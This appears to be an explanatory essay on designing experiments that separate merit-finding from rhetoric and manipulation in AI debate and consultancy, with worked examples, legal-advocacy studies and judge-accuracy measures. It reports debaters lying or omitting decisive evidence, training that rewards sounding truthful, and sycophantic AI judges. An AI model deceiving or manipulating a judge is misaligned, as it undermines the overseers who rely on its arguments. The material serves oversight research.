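# How to tell whether a stronger advocate wins by finding better arguments or by arguing more persuasively

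## What it means to win on the merits

Courts, committees and some AI researchers settle questions by listening to advocates. An advocate is a person or AI system that argues for an assigned answer, and a judge is one that hears the arguments and picks an answer. In a debate, two advocates argue for opposing answers before one judge. In a consultancy, a single advocate argues and the judge may question that advocate. AI researchers study both set-ups, partly because debate might let people supervise systems that know more than they do. An advocate's win rate is the share of trials in which the judge picks its assigned answer. Some advocates have much higher win rates than others, but we can't tell why from the win rate alone.

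*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reproduces a debate about why Pashkov, a Russian spy in the science fiction story "The Cool War", sold small arms to some Cubans. One advocate, whom we'll call S for stronger, had to argue for the correct answer, that Pashkov wanted a scapegoat for his own plans. The other, W for weaker, had to argue that Pashkov wanted the Cubans to make trouble for the Americans. Both advocates could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and the short passages they quoted. The transcript covers only this one debate, but suppose that S usually beats W.

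W had good evidence in a remark Pashkov makes while dealing with the Cubans: "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." After the opening statements, the judge put 70% on W's answer. S regained some of the judge's confidence in the next round, and then quoted a sentence in which Pashkov drops an invoice, taken earlier from the Cubans, on the front seat of a stolen car. The car is found with the invoice in it, and two Cuban agents are arrested. The judge then put 99% on S's answer.

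Someone who saw only the verdict could explain it in three ways. S may have found a decisive point that W missed. S may have had the same points as W and put them better. Or S may have misled the judge, say by inventing the sentence about the invoice. The transcript mostly supports the first explanation. The judge's probability jumped after S quoted the invoice sentence, and S couldn't have made it up because the debate platform marks verbatim quotations. W even quoted the passage in which the invoice goes into Pashkov's pocket, apparently without noticing that it helped S. But the judge's second reason was that W had contested none of S's evidence, which depends as much on how W argued as on what the story says.

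### The parts of an advocate's work

An advocate has to find points, choose which ones to use, put them in order and word them. Cicero's *De Inventione*, excerpted in *Cicero on Practical Rhetoric*, already separates invention (discovering arguments) from arrangement and expression. The Roman teacher Quintilian wrote in *Institutio Oratoria* (1920 translation) that deciding which argument to put forward takes as much care as deciding how to prove it.

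Cicero's definition of invention covers "valid or seemingly valid arguments", so an advocate can be good at invention without being good at finding arguments that have merit. Merit-finding here means discovering and selecting considerations that really bear on the question and support the answer. Rhetorical skill is the ability to make the same considerations more convincing through wording, order, tone or apparent confidence. This division is approximate.

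Selective evidence can also mislead a judge, even when every quotation is accurate. Michael and colleagues also ran the Pashkov question as a consultancy, with a human consultant arguing for the wrong answer. The judge asked outright what someone on the other side would cite. The consultant mentioned the Cubans' arrest and the cache of arms and called the case a tough sell, but never said that Pashkov had planted the invoice. The judge ended at 60% for the wrong answer, while suspecting that the consultant might be hiding something. The transcript doesn't show whether the consultant hid the planting on purpose or missed it, but the omission misled the judge either way.

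The phrase "the same points" is also ambiguous. When two GPT-4 advocates debated the question, the one with the correct answer asserted in its opening statement that Pashkov had left the invoice to frame the Cubans. The judge, who had started at 60% for that answer, dropped to 50% and stayed there for several rounds. This advocate made S's decisive point from the beginning if a point is only a claim, but not if a point includes the evidence for the claim, because in those rounds it never quoted the sentence in which Pashkov drops the invoice.

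Without a shared rule, people count arguments differently. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026), a study of AI judges in legal disputes, two research assistants counted the separate arguments in fifty AI-written submissions. Their counts matched for only one submission, because one assistant divided the text into larger pieces. An experiment that credits S with a new point therefore needs a written rule for what counts as a point.

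### Eloquence and manipulation

Manipulation means moving a judge by means that bypass or corrupt its reasoning, such as fabricated evidence or pressure. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, distinguishes it from rational persuasion by the process used. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and succeeds only if these survive the listener's scrutiny. Manipulation gets around or weakens the listener's capacity to reason by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. On this view, manipulation isn't an extreme form of eloquence, and a very persuasive advocate needn't be even slightly dishonest. An advocate who finds a vivid phrase for a true and relevant fact, for example, hasn't deceived anybody, because the judge can check the fact as easily as before.

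Philosophers have had trouble defining manipulation precisely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into those that treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and each kind has cases it handles poorly. If every non-rational influence counted as manipulation, it would include showing people graphic pictures of what smoking does, or dressing up for an interview. Counting only hidden influence would exclude nagging and peer pressure, because their targets can hardly fail to notice them. The philosopher Claudia Mills, whom the entry quotes, describes a manipulator as someone who knowingly offers faulty arguments disguised as sound ones.

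That last condition is hard for an experimenter to check, because they can't observe what an AI advocate knew or intended and can only ask a human one. The definition above is therefore based on the means an advocate uses, not on intent. As a result, a misreading passed on in good faith can be classed with a lie, so it's worth recording the two separately where the evidence allows. Apparent confidence is also a borderline case, since stating a strong point firmly is rhetoric but stating a guess as a certainty misreports the evidence.

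An argument can contain a manipulative move and still win for other reasons. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 participants, who discussed policy, finance or health with Gemini 3 Pro or read static information cards. How often the model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how well it changed people's beliefs and behaviour. The researchers call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy", leaving out the word "manipulative", because ordinary persuasion in the conversation may have produced the change.

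### The problem of clarity

Clarity fits badly on either side of the line between merit and rhetoric. S's opening statement in the Pashkov debate quoted the discovery of a cache of small arms. The judge missed it, complained that S hadn't mentioned arms at all, and leaned towards the wrong answer partly for that reason. S pointed to the words, and the judge later admitted the slip. On that point S had added no evidence, only made it harder to overlook, and the judge was better off for it. (S brought new quotations in the same turn, so clarity can't take credit for the whole recovery.)

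Suttle and Lillis distinguish an advocate who identifies a novel point from one who makes the same points more convincingly, whether through style, logical structure or anything else. They argue that a novel point gives the judge a perspective it might otherwise lack and so plausibly improves the decision, whereas better presentation adds no information that could improve it. That would be right for a judge with unlimited attention. Actual judges skim and lose track of the argument. They often need logical structure to see that a premise supports a conclusion, and a reason they don't grasp can't improve their decision.

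Clarity can also mislead, though, so it shouldn't automatically count as merit. In *The seductions of clarity*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes understanding, a successful grasp of parts of the world and their relationships, from the feeling of clarity that often accompanies it. He offers the plausible hypothesis that people, having limited time to think, treat the feeling as a signal that they have thought enough. Anyone who can produce the feeling without the understanding can then get a listener to stop inquiring before noticing the flaws. Manipulators even have an advantage, since a story that doesn't have to be accurate can be as tidy as its author likes. Nguyen supports the hypothesis with cases such as conspiracy theories, not with a measured effect on judges. Still, W's case has some of the same appeal. The argument that the arms are for use against the Americans, because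 the Cold War puts the Russians and the Cubans on one side and the Americans on the other, is easy to follow but wrong.

The experimenter has to decide before seeing the results whether clarity counts as merit or as rhetoric, because a good part of S's apparent merit could depend on the choice. Counting it as rhetoric gives a clean test of what S's points contribute, but it treats skill at explaining as if it were spin. Counting it as merit requires some check that the judge understood the reason and didn't merely feel that it was clear. It is probably safest to give clarity its own category and report the result both ways, once with clarity counted as merit and once with it counted as rhetoric.

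### Three standards of merit

Winning "on the merits" can mean that the winning conclusion is true, that the argument for it is sound, or that the argument improves the judge's decision. People rarely separate these because they often occur together.

A bad argument can have a true conclusion. Suppose an advocate argues that Russian spies in Cold War fiction always frame their allies, and that Pashkov, being such a spy, therefore sold the arms to frame the Cubans. The conclusion is true, but the first premise is false. The judge of the GPT-4 debate initially gave the right answer a 60% chance based on not much more than this, remarking that it seemed like a government tactic. Advocates also sometimes lie in defense of the true answer. Michael and colleagues describe at least one debater who thought a deliberate lie was the best way to defend it. In 8% of the human debates that judges got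 wrong, the advocate for the correct answer had been caught saying something false, deliberately or by mistake.

An argument is sound in the strict logical sense if its premises are true and its conclusion must follow from them, so a sound argument always has a true conclusion. Hardly any argument about motives, law or policy meets that test. A more workable test is whether the premises are true and really support the conclusion, though an argument can pass it and still lead to a false answer. For example, Pashkov's remark about a disturbance near the United States is genuine and is some evidence for W's answer, but the invoice outweighs it.

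The standard of improving the decision calls for a comparison with what the judge would have thought otherwise. Where the correct answer is known, Michael and colleagues measure the information a judge gains as

log₂(final probability ÷ initial probability),

taking both probabilities for the correct answer. In the human debate about Pashkov the judge moved from 0.5 to 0.99, a gain of about 0.99 bits. In the consultancy the judge moved from 0.5 to 0.4, a loss of about 0.32 bits. The measure applies to the whole exchange, however, and doesn't say which advocate supplied the gain. It can also reward an argument for odd reasons. Judges in the same study did better when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer than when it argued for the right one, perhaps because a clumsy lie gives itself away. Those were bad arguments for false conclusions, and judges decided better after hearing them.

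Not every question allows all three standards. Suttle and Lillis used fifteen appeal cases in which the court had split, reasoning that competent experts disagree about them. In such a case, an experimenter can still examine the reasoning or check whether an advocate raised something new, but has no agreed answer to score the judge against.

### Why the cause of a win matters

Rewarding advocates for winning encourages whatever made them win. Critics of adversarial trials have long complained that outcomes depend on differences in lawyers' skill and on the tricks they know. A more stubborn judge would not fix this. Suttle and Lillis point out that a judge is bad if they never yield to a compelling argument or if they always side with the most convincing advocate.

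The same problem arises in training AI systems. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's ratings of its outputs. Michael and colleagues warn that if the raters can't tell true outputs from false ones, this method only trains the model to sound truthful. Training on debate verdicts replaces the ratings with a judge's decisions, which helps only to the extent that better evidence and reasoning win. Debaters' instructions don't usually separate better reasoning from more persuasive delivery. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) instructs its AI debaters to use both logical reasoning and persuasive rhetoric, with winning as the primary objective, so a system that improved at either would be following its instructions.

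Michael and colleagues suggest that putting the same model on both sides might remove differences in skill. That should make the contest fairer, but it doesn't show what the model is good at. Two copies competing against each other will each win about half the time, whether the model has learned to find evidence or to spin it.

The experiments have to answer a causal question about the stronger advocate, S, and the weaker one, W. If the judge, the disputes and the assigned answers stayed the same, how often would W win with S's points, and S with W's? How often would S still win without the moves that bypass the judge's reasoning? The answers needn't add up to S's whole advantage, because many of S's wins may depend on having both good points and a good style. S might lose with a decisive point that nobody could follow, or with a good style and nothing to say.

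## Measuring the stronger advocate's advantage fairly

The stronger advocate may beat the weaker one regularly for reasons unrelated to skill. It may have had the easier side more often, spoken at a better moment, written more, or chosen disputes that were hard to lose. An experimenter has to rule these out first, because otherwise there may be no advantage in skill to explain.

The choice of cases is the hardest of these to correct afterwards. In *The Luck of the Draw*, Abrams and Yoon (2007) give the example of an attorney from a top law school who may win more acquittals and shorter sentences than a more effective rival by picking defendants with good chances. Randomly assigning disputes and sides solves this problem, because neither advocate then has easier work on average. Comparing only cases that look alike on paper solves it only partly, because they may still differ in ways nobody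 recorded.

### Exchanging sides and speaking order

Random assignment balances the sides only on average. Side-flipping balances them exactly, by running each dispute twice with the advocates' assigned answers exchanged. In the Pashkov dispute, S would argue once that Pashkov wanted a scapegoat and once that he wanted trouble for the Americans, with W taking the other answer each time. With human judges the two runs need different people, since nobody can hear a dispute afresh the second time. If the answers are A and B, S's side-averaged win rate is

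½ × (S's win rate when arguing A + S's win rate when arguing B).

Suppose S wins 85% of the time when arguing A and 45% when arguing B. Its side-averaged win rate is 65%, 15 points above the 50% expected of equal advocates. The benefit of arguing A is 20 points, half the difference between the two rates. An experimenter who always gave S answer A would credit it with a 35-point advantage instead of 15. One who always gave S answer B would conclude that S was the weaker advocate. Random assignment without flipping leaves a smaller error. If S drew A in 55 of 100 trials, its win rate would be about 67% instead of 65%.

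The average can also understate how much the advocates differ. If A wins whoever argues for it, each advocate gets one win and one loss, which pulls the average towards 50%. For example, if the same answer wins both times in 60 of 100 disputes, S wins from both sides in 30 and W wins from both sides in 10, S's win rate is only 60%. But S won three quarters of the 40 disputes in which the choice of advocate made the difference. Both figures are worth reporting, because a win rate near 50% may only mean that one answer was much easier to defend in most of the disputes.

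Flipping sides doesn't help with order if S always speaks first. Order reversal repeats the trial with the advocates' places exchanged, and combining it with side-flipping gives four trials per dispute. The made-up example above might then look like this:

| S's win rate | S goes first | S goes second |
|---|---|---|
| S argues A | 90% | 80% |
| S argues B | 50% | 40% |

The average is still 65%, and the table shows that going first adds 5 points. To reverse the order when the advocates write without seeing each other's work, the experimenter can swap the two texts on the page. If the advocates answer each other, the experimenter has to hold the debate again with the turns swapped, because the second speaker can rebut the first.

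Researchers can also estimate a judge's preference for a position and subtract it. Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, have an AI judge compare two texts and name the features on which they differ. When it names a feature, they model the probability that it favours the first text as

σ(Δ + β),

where Δ is the first text's true lead on that feature, β is the judge's preference for whatever comes first, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. For two equally good texts Δ is 0, so with a β of 0.4 the first would win about 60% of the time. Arnaudo and colleagues randomise the order as well, which makes the estimated scores depend much less on getting β exactly right.

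Length is easier to control. Arnaudo and colleagues list a preference for longer texts among the known biases of AI judges, and a longer text also has room for more points. Suttle and Lillis held their AI advocates to 300 words. Such a limit stops an advocate from winning just by writing more, but the four advocates still fitted in different numbers of arguments. The limit also affects which skill the experiment measures, because an advocate with a subtle point that takes 600 words to explain loses more from it than one with a simple point. Nor does it equalise preparation. Suttle and Lillis allowed Claude Sonnet 4.5 twice as much reasoning before it wrote as Gemini 3 Pro, so they compared the models as configured rather than at equal effort.

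### How much the advocate matters to AI judges

Suttle and Lillis took their fifteen split appeals in equal numbers from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) wrote a total of 1,200 arguments, covering both sides of every case. Each trial used a randomly drawn case and one randomly drawn argument for each party, always from different advocates. An AI judge then decided the case as a court in that country would. The same trials went to 20 judge configurations, which used large and small models with varying amounts of reasoning and gave about 24,000 verdicts in total.

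(Suttle and Lillis describe the order of the arguments as random, but they also write that the party that won the real case always came first. Either way, chance decided which advocate spoke for which party, so no advocate could expect to gain from its position.)

For each pair of advocates they calculate the judge's pairwise persuadability,

p₂ = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n,

where m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of trials that each advocate won against the other and n is the number of trials between them. If S wins 75 trials out of 100 and W wins 25, p₂ is 50/200, or 0.25. This is just the distance between S's win rate and 50%. It runs from 0, when the two advocates do equally well, to 0.5, when one of them always wins.

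Population persuadability extends this to a whole set of advocates. It is the sum of |m₁ − m₂| over all pairs, divided by twice the total number of trials. If three pairs meet 100 times each and finish 75–25, 60–40 and 50–50, the population persuadability is (50 + 20 + 0)/600, or about 0.12.

The judges' population persuadability ranged from about 0.08 to 0.20, so the stronger advocate in a pair typically won between 58% and 70% of the time. For the strongest advocate against the weakest, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, p₂ ranged from 0.13 to 0.41 depending on the judge, which means win rates from 63% to just over 90%. The advocates argued for randomly chosen parties, so the merits of the cases can't explain differences this large.

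The lowest figures contain some noise. The formula ignores which advocate won, so even a judge that favours neither will score above zero whenever one wins more often by chance. With about 100 trials per pair, as here, such a judge would average about 0.04. Suttle and Lillis still found that every judge's result was statistically significant. A bigger limitation is that the thousands of trials cover only fifteen cases. Persuadability was lower in the Irish cases than in the American ones in 34 of 40 comparisons, so other cases could well give different figures.

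Suttle and Lillis tested the effect of order by rerunning the trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 with the parties and their arguments in reverse order. The verdict changed in 11% of trials for the most consistent judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and in 58% for the least consistent, GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning. Of the twenty judges, three significantly favoured the first position and five the second. Averaging over both orders cancels such a preference. But GPT-5-nano had almost no overall preference, choosing the first party 51% of the time, even though its verdict changed in most trials.

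Some verdicts would have changed even if the order had stayed the same, because an AI judge can answer the same prompt differently when asked twice. Suttle and Lillis measured how consistently each judge decided the cases without any arguments. Gemini 3.1 Pro, at its higher reasoning setting, gave its usual answer 92% of the time. Two runs of a judge with that consistency would disagree in 8% to 15% of trials, depending on whether its lapses cluster in a few close cases, so the new order may not explain any of the 11% of verdicts that Gemini changed. The evidence of an order effect is clearer for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which gave its usual answer 97% of the time without arguments but changed 18% of its verdicts when the order changed. But hearing two competing arguments may also make a judge less consistent, so rerunning the same trials in the same order would give a better baseline.

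### Judges that guess

A p₂ near zero could come from at least three kinds of judge that advocates can't sway. One decides each case on its own view of the law, another always picks the party it reads about first, and a third flips a coin. S wins half its trials before each of them, as long as random assignment gives it each party and each position equally often.

GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest population persuadability of all twenty configurations, at 0.08 to 0.09. Suttle and Lillis suspected that it scored low because it couldn't tell the stronger argument from the weaker, rather than because it judged independently, and ran one-sided trials to check. They first asked each judge to decide a case from the facts and the legal question, with no arguments. Then they presented the case again with a single argument by GPT-5.1 for the party the judge had rejected.

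GPT-5-nano switched to that party in 82% of trials. A judge choosing at random would have switched in about half, so GPT-5-nano was evidently following the only argument it was given. Gemini 3.1 Pro switched in just 7% and GPT-5.1 in 17%, both at their higher reasoning settings. Those two also had low persuadability when they heard both sides, but their low persuadability probably does reflect their own views.

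One-sided trials can mislead too. In a second version, Suttle and Lillis left the judge's original answer in the conversation before presenting the opposing argument. They expected judges to stick to that answer, and some did. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched in 55% of these trials, compared with 11% when it saw only the argument. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with the user. A judge may give in to a user who seems to disagree without finding the argument convincing, so the version without the earlier answer is a better test of whether the argument convinced the judge.

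Guessing by the judge makes S's advantage look smaller than it is. If S wins 80% of the trials that a judge decides on the arguments, but the judge guesses in half of all trials, S's overall win rate is only 65%. In general, if a judge guesses in a share g of trials, S's lead over 50% is multiplied by (1 − g). When the judge guesses often, a 50% win rate is therefore poor evidence that S and W are equally good. An experimenter should at least report how often reversing the order changes the verdict, alongside the win rate.

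### What past debates can reveal

Researchers can look for what makes advocates win in the many records of past debates. Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues (2017), in *Winning on the Merits*, studied 118 public debates staged by Intelligence Squared U.S. The audience voted before and after each debate, and the side that gained more votes won. The researchers' model divided each transcript into topics and treated every topic as either strong or weak for each side. The researchers didn't label which topics were strong. The model inferred this from the speakers' language, using the relationships between language, topic strength and victory that it had learned from other debates.

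The model correctly predicted the winner in 74% of debates, compared with 66% for a model that used only linguistic features. In a set this size, that is 87 correct predictions compared with 78. Three human raters, who didn't know the results, then judged topics from twenty of the debates. On average, they rated 44% of the winners' topics and 30% of the losers' as strong. This is some evidence that the winners had better material, though the raters agreed with one another only modestly.

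The winners were not necessarily better at finding material, because each debate took place only once and we don't know how the losers would have done on the winning side. For instance, winning teams changed the subject to a topic that was strong for them in 61% of their topic shifts, compared with 54% for losing teams. They may have been better at steering the discussion, or just had more strong topics to steer towards.

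The linguistic features are just as ambiguous. Speakers with strong topics said "we" more often and used more concrete words, while speakers with weak topics said "you" more often. A model can use these habits to predict who will win because they correlate with winning or losing, but a debater with a weak case who replaced every "you" with "we" would still have a weak case. For the same reason, the extra eight percentage points don't measure the share of victories that content caused. The linguistic features already carry some information about content, partly because style varies with the strength of a topic and partly because they include features such as the use of numbers and replies to an opponent's argument. Wang and colleagues call their task "fundamentally predictive". They also conclude that content plays a crucial role in who wins, which may well be true, but the accuracy figures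 can't establish it.

Newer methods have the same limitation. Arnaudo and colleagues applied their pairwise comparisons to arguments from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and found several features "associated with persuasion". These features are easier to interpret than those of many earlier models, but the posters chose what to argue and which discussions to join, so a feature may correlate with success because it's common in discussions where people are easier to persuade.

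Randomly assigning advocates doesn't remove this problem if the advocates then choose their own arguments. Suttle and Lillis sorted the main argument of each submission by type. Submissions that relied mainly on the purpose of a law won less often than those that relied on its text, and submissions that opened with a precedent did better before most judges than those that opened with the text. Suttle and Lillis warn advocates against concluding that they should cite more precedents and talk less about purpose, because a favourable precedent isn't always available and advocates may turn to purpose when they have nothing better. Certain arguments are therefore more common in strong cases, which would often win without them. GPT-5.1, the most successful advocate, relied mainly on purpose in 36% of its submissions, compared with 55% to 66% for the other three, which hints that the choice of argument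 itself matters. To test this, an experimenter would have to decide which arguments the advocates use.

### Lawyers assigned by chance

Some courts assign lawyers in a way that comes close to an experiment. In Clark County, Nevada, which includes Las Vegas, the public defender's office books its lawyers for hearing dates months ahead, before the court assigns cases to those dates, so nobody knows which defendants each lawyer will get. Abrams and Yoon used this to compare 76 public defenders across 11,866 felony cases that opened between 2003 and 2005. They first compared the lawyers' defendants and found no significant differences in age, sex or race.

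Overall, 39% of defendants went to prison or jail. Defendants whose lawyers ranked at the 90th percentile were 14 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those whose lawyers ranked at the 10th. Abrams and Yoon report the gap in sentence length between the same percentiles inconsistently, as 1.2 months in the introduction and 5.8 months in the results. Sentences were about 17% shorter when the lawyer had ten more years of experience, but the rank of the lawyer's law school made no significant difference.

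The 14 points probably include some luck. The lawyers averaged about 156 cases each, and with that many cases, chance alone would produce a gap of about 10 points between the 10th and 90th percentiles of a group of equally good lawyers. Abrams and Yoon could firmly reject the idea that their lawyers were equally good, but the true spread may well be smaller than the measured one. Anyone who ranks many AI advocates on a modest number of disputes will have the same problem.

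Mikdash, Hoekstra and Oh corrected for it in *Attorney Value-Added and Racial Disparities in the Criminal Justice System* (2026). They studied 180 lawyers and 20,895 misdemeanour charges in Travis County, Texas, where a rotating list assigns lawyers to defendants who can't afford one. For each month, they scored lawyers on their cases from other months and moved the less reliable scores towards the average. Going from a lawyer at the 10th percentile to one at the 90th raised the chance of a dismissal by 6 percentage points, against an average of 53%. (The correction may not be why this is less than 14, since misdemeanour dismissals and felony sentences are different outcomes.) They also credited each case to the first lawyer assigned, even in the 9% of cases where another lawyer took over, because the replacements might not be random. The same rule makes sense when an AI advocate refuses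 to argue a side, because dropping those trials would let the advocate choose its cases.

Random assignment can uncover a real advantage that confounds hide in ordinary records, as well as expose a false one. In Philadelphia, public defenders represented every fifth murder defendant who couldn't afford a lawyer, and court-appointed private lawyers represented the rest. Anderson and Heaton, in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, found that the public defenders reduced the murder conviction rate by 19% and the chance of a life sentence by 62%. Their estimates from older methods that don't rely on random assignment were far smaller.

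Comparing defendants charged together is the closest thing to giving two advocates the same dispute. Shem-Tov did this in *Make or Buy?* with cases from San Francisco, where some co-defendants had a public defender and others had a court-appointed private lawyer. The public defenders reduced the chance of a prison sentence by 22% and the length of prison sentences by 10%. Co-defendants may have played different parts in the crime, so the comparison also depends on Shem-Tov's evidence that the choice of lawyer was close to random.

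These studies show that the lawyer affects the result, but they reveal little about how. Public defenders in Philadelphia worked in pairs with investigators, and they had money for expert witnesses that appointed lawyers had to request from a judge. Anderson and Heaton interviewed judges and lawyers, who described institutional reasons why appointed lawyers prepared their cases less well. The measured effect includes these differences as well as any difference in the lawyers' own ability. Likewise, if an AI advocate had better search tools or more time to reason, its measured advantage would include the effect of those resources along with its own ability.

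In Clark County far fewer than 5% of felony cases went to trial, so most of the lawyers' work took place in private. Abrams and Yoon could see that experienced lawyers' clients were less likely to plead guilty to the original charge, but not what those lawyers had said to get a better offer. They suggest that experience may bring knowledge of the law, or familiarity with the local police, prosecutors and judges. In Travis County the better lawyers were, if anything, less experienced, and race, experience and attendance at a top law school together explained only 8% of the variation in quality. Mikdash and colleagues list possible explanations for the rest, including skill at finding evidence, skill at negotiating and effort. Their measure counts only dismissals, so a lawyer who found evidence that cleared the client would get the same credit as one who charmed the prosecutor or one who misled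 the prosecutor undetected.

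## Assigning the same advocate to the true and the false answer

A lawyer who wins more dismissals may be clearing more innocent clients, more guilty ones or both. We usually can't tell which from court records, because a dismissal doesn't establish that the client was innocent. An experimenter can avoid this problem by using questions with known answers and having the same advocate argue sometimes for the true answer and sometimes for the false one. The experimenter can then see how much the advocate's success depends on being right.

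### Setting up the comparison

The questions need answers that the experimenter knows and the judge can't easily check. Michael and colleagues used reading-comprehension questions that most readers got wrong when they had only 45 seconds with the story, but every reader got right with unlimited time. General knowledge hardly helped the judges, because the stories were fiction. In 91% of the debates, judges began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

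The debaters called even these official answers arguable in 10% of debates and leaned towards calling them wrong in another 3%. Michael and colleagues therefore estimated that a judge could reach only about 92.5% accuracy.

Each advocate argues for both answers to every question, against the same opponent. The experimenter also has to hide clues about which advocate has the false answer. In Michael and colleagues' debates, people defending the wrong answer often took longer to write their speeches, so the judge saw neither speech until both were ready.

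Finally, the experimenter calculates each advocate's win rate separately for the two sides. Suppose that two strong advocates, X and Y, each win 70% of their debates against W:

| | Wins with the true answer | Wins with the false answer | Overall win rate | Truth advantage | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 50% | 70% | 40 points | 70% |
| Y | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 points | 50% |

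Truth advantage is how much more often an advocate wins when assigned the correct answer than when assigned the wrong one. Judge accuracy is the share of trials in which the judge picks the correct answer. When X argues for the true answer, the judge is right whenever X wins, which is 90% of the time. When X argues for the false answer, the judge is right whenever W wins, which is 50% of the time. The average is 70%. The same calculation for Y averages 70% and 30%, so Y's judge does no better than someone tossing a coin. In general, if advocates argue for each answer equally often,

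judge accuracy = 50% + ½ × truth advantage.

X's 40-point truth advantage depends on both advocates and the judge. W has the same advantage against X, since it wins 50% of the time with the true answer and 10% with the false one. To find out what X contributes, the experimenter also needs debates between two copies of W.

If judge accuracy in those debates is 55%, a copy of W wins 55% of the time with the true answer and 45% with the false one. Replacing that copy with X adds 35 points on the true side and only 5 on the false side. But if accuracy between two copies of W is 75%, X adds 15 points on the true side and 25 on the false side. In that case, X makes the judge less accurate on average, even though X has a large truth advantage.

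### Good evidence for wrong answers

Y wins just as often with false answers as with true ones. This doesn't prove that Y relies on rhetoric, because false answers often have real evidence in their favour, such as Pashkov's remark about a disturbance near the United States. Suppose every story contains several passages that favour each answer, and Y finds all of them while W finds half. Y could then win on both sides by quoting accurately and writing plainly. This would be merit-finding, but it wouldn't improve judge accuracy, because half the time Y would be presenting the better evidence for the wrong answer.

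X's truth advantage doesn't prove that X finds better arguments either. X and W may find the same passages, but X may explain them more clearly, and clear explanation may help more when the facts fit together. Comparing win rates on the two sides shows whether an advocate's skill helps the judge, but not which skill it is.

Sometimes a sound argument also leads to a correct answer that the answer key marks as false. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes a programming problem that asks for a series covering a range of dates, including the first and the last. From 1 to 10 January that should be ten days, but the official test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten, and the judge accepted them, but they failed the test. An AI-based review flagged at least one flaw in 57% of the 1,140 problems in that collection, so Elasky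 and colleagues left it out of their main experiments. Had they included it, they would have counted some good arguments as successful deceptions.

### Discriminating better or agreeing more

A judge that hears from one advocate can become more accurate without getting better at telling true answers from false ones. Signal detection theory, a framework psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, distinguishes these changes by comparing how often the judge accepts true answers with how often it accepts false ones. The gap between the two rates grows when the judge discriminates better, but both rates rise when it simply agrees with the advocate more often.

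*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a post about the same research, gives the example of a judge that accepts every answer. If 60.8% of the answers are correct, the judge's accuracy is 60.8%, although it does not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Youden's J, a measure from medical testing, reveals this. It is the acceptance rate for correct answers minus the acceptance rate for wrong ones, which here is 100% − 100%, or zero. When the experimenter assigns the answers, Youden's J is the same as the truth advantage in a consultancy.

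In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, a strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In the consultancy version the strong model also defended its solution. The debate version added a critic, a second copy of the strong model, which decided whether it agreed with the solution and explained why. For the 119 puzzles that Claude Opus 4.6 solved and Opus 4.5 judged, Elasky and colleagues' error rates work out like this:

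| What the judge saw | Accepted correct solutions | Accepted wrong solutions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 65% | 40% | 25 points |
| Solution and defence | 96% | 70% | 26 points |
| Solution, defence and critic | 99% | 47% | 52 points |

The defence raised the judge's accuracy from 63% to 70%, mostly because the judge accepted more solutions, both correct and wrong, and 61% of all the solutions were correct. Elasky and colleagues write that consultancy raises agreement "indiscriminately". But adding the critic doubled the gap between correct and wrong solutions.

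That verdict on the defence depends on the measure, however. The difference in percentage points can hide an improvement when one rate is close to 100% and has little room to rise. Signal detection theory has another measure,

d′ = z(acceptance rate for correct answers) − z(acceptance rate for wrong answers),

where z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. By this measure the defence did help the judge discriminate, because d′ rose from about 0.6 to 1.2. It's safest to report both acceptance rates, since readers can calculate either measure from them.

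The critic's effect varied between pairs of models. When Qwen3.5-35B judged solutions by the larger Qwen3.5-122B, seeing the critic's opening statement lowered its acceptance of wrong solutions by 35 points and raised its acceptance of correct ones by 2. Opus 4.5, as a judge, accepted 33 points more of the correct solutions and 9 points more of the wrong ones after seeing the statement, so it got better at telling them apart even though it accepted more of both. The acceptance rates of two other judges, gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-4B, barely changed.

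Elasky and colleagues compared judges' recall, the share of a given class of cases they label correctly, when the critic was right and when it was wrong. Recall fell from 0.875 with a right critic to 0.466 with a wrong one for Qwen3.5-35B, from 0.903 to 0.564 for gpt-oss-20B, and from 0.775 to 0.522 for Qwen3-4B. Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judges mostly accepted the critic's view without scrutiny, despite instructions to check the solution themselves.

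Rubber-stamping probably isn't the whole explanation. The critics chose their own positions, so they were wrong mainly on hard questions, which the judge might have got wrong anyway. The judge and critic also came from the same family of models and may share blind spots. A review of the transcripts found that when a critic was present, Qwen3.5-35B did some checking of its own in at least 97% of its correct verdicts. But the review's checking rates leave out the incorrect verdicts, where rubber-stamping would do the most harm. To separate the effect of deference from that of question difficulty, an experimenter could assign the critic's position at random and give different judges the same solution with a critic arguing for it or against it.

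### Debates before judges with balanced beliefs

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* comes closer to the design in the worked example. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements about technical subjects that most people don't know well, such as the history of supersonic airliners. The study recruited 507 human judges for five conditions. In each, about half the judges started with a correct general belief about the subject and half with a mistaken one. If most judges had started with the correct belief, the advocate for the true answer would have had an advantage.

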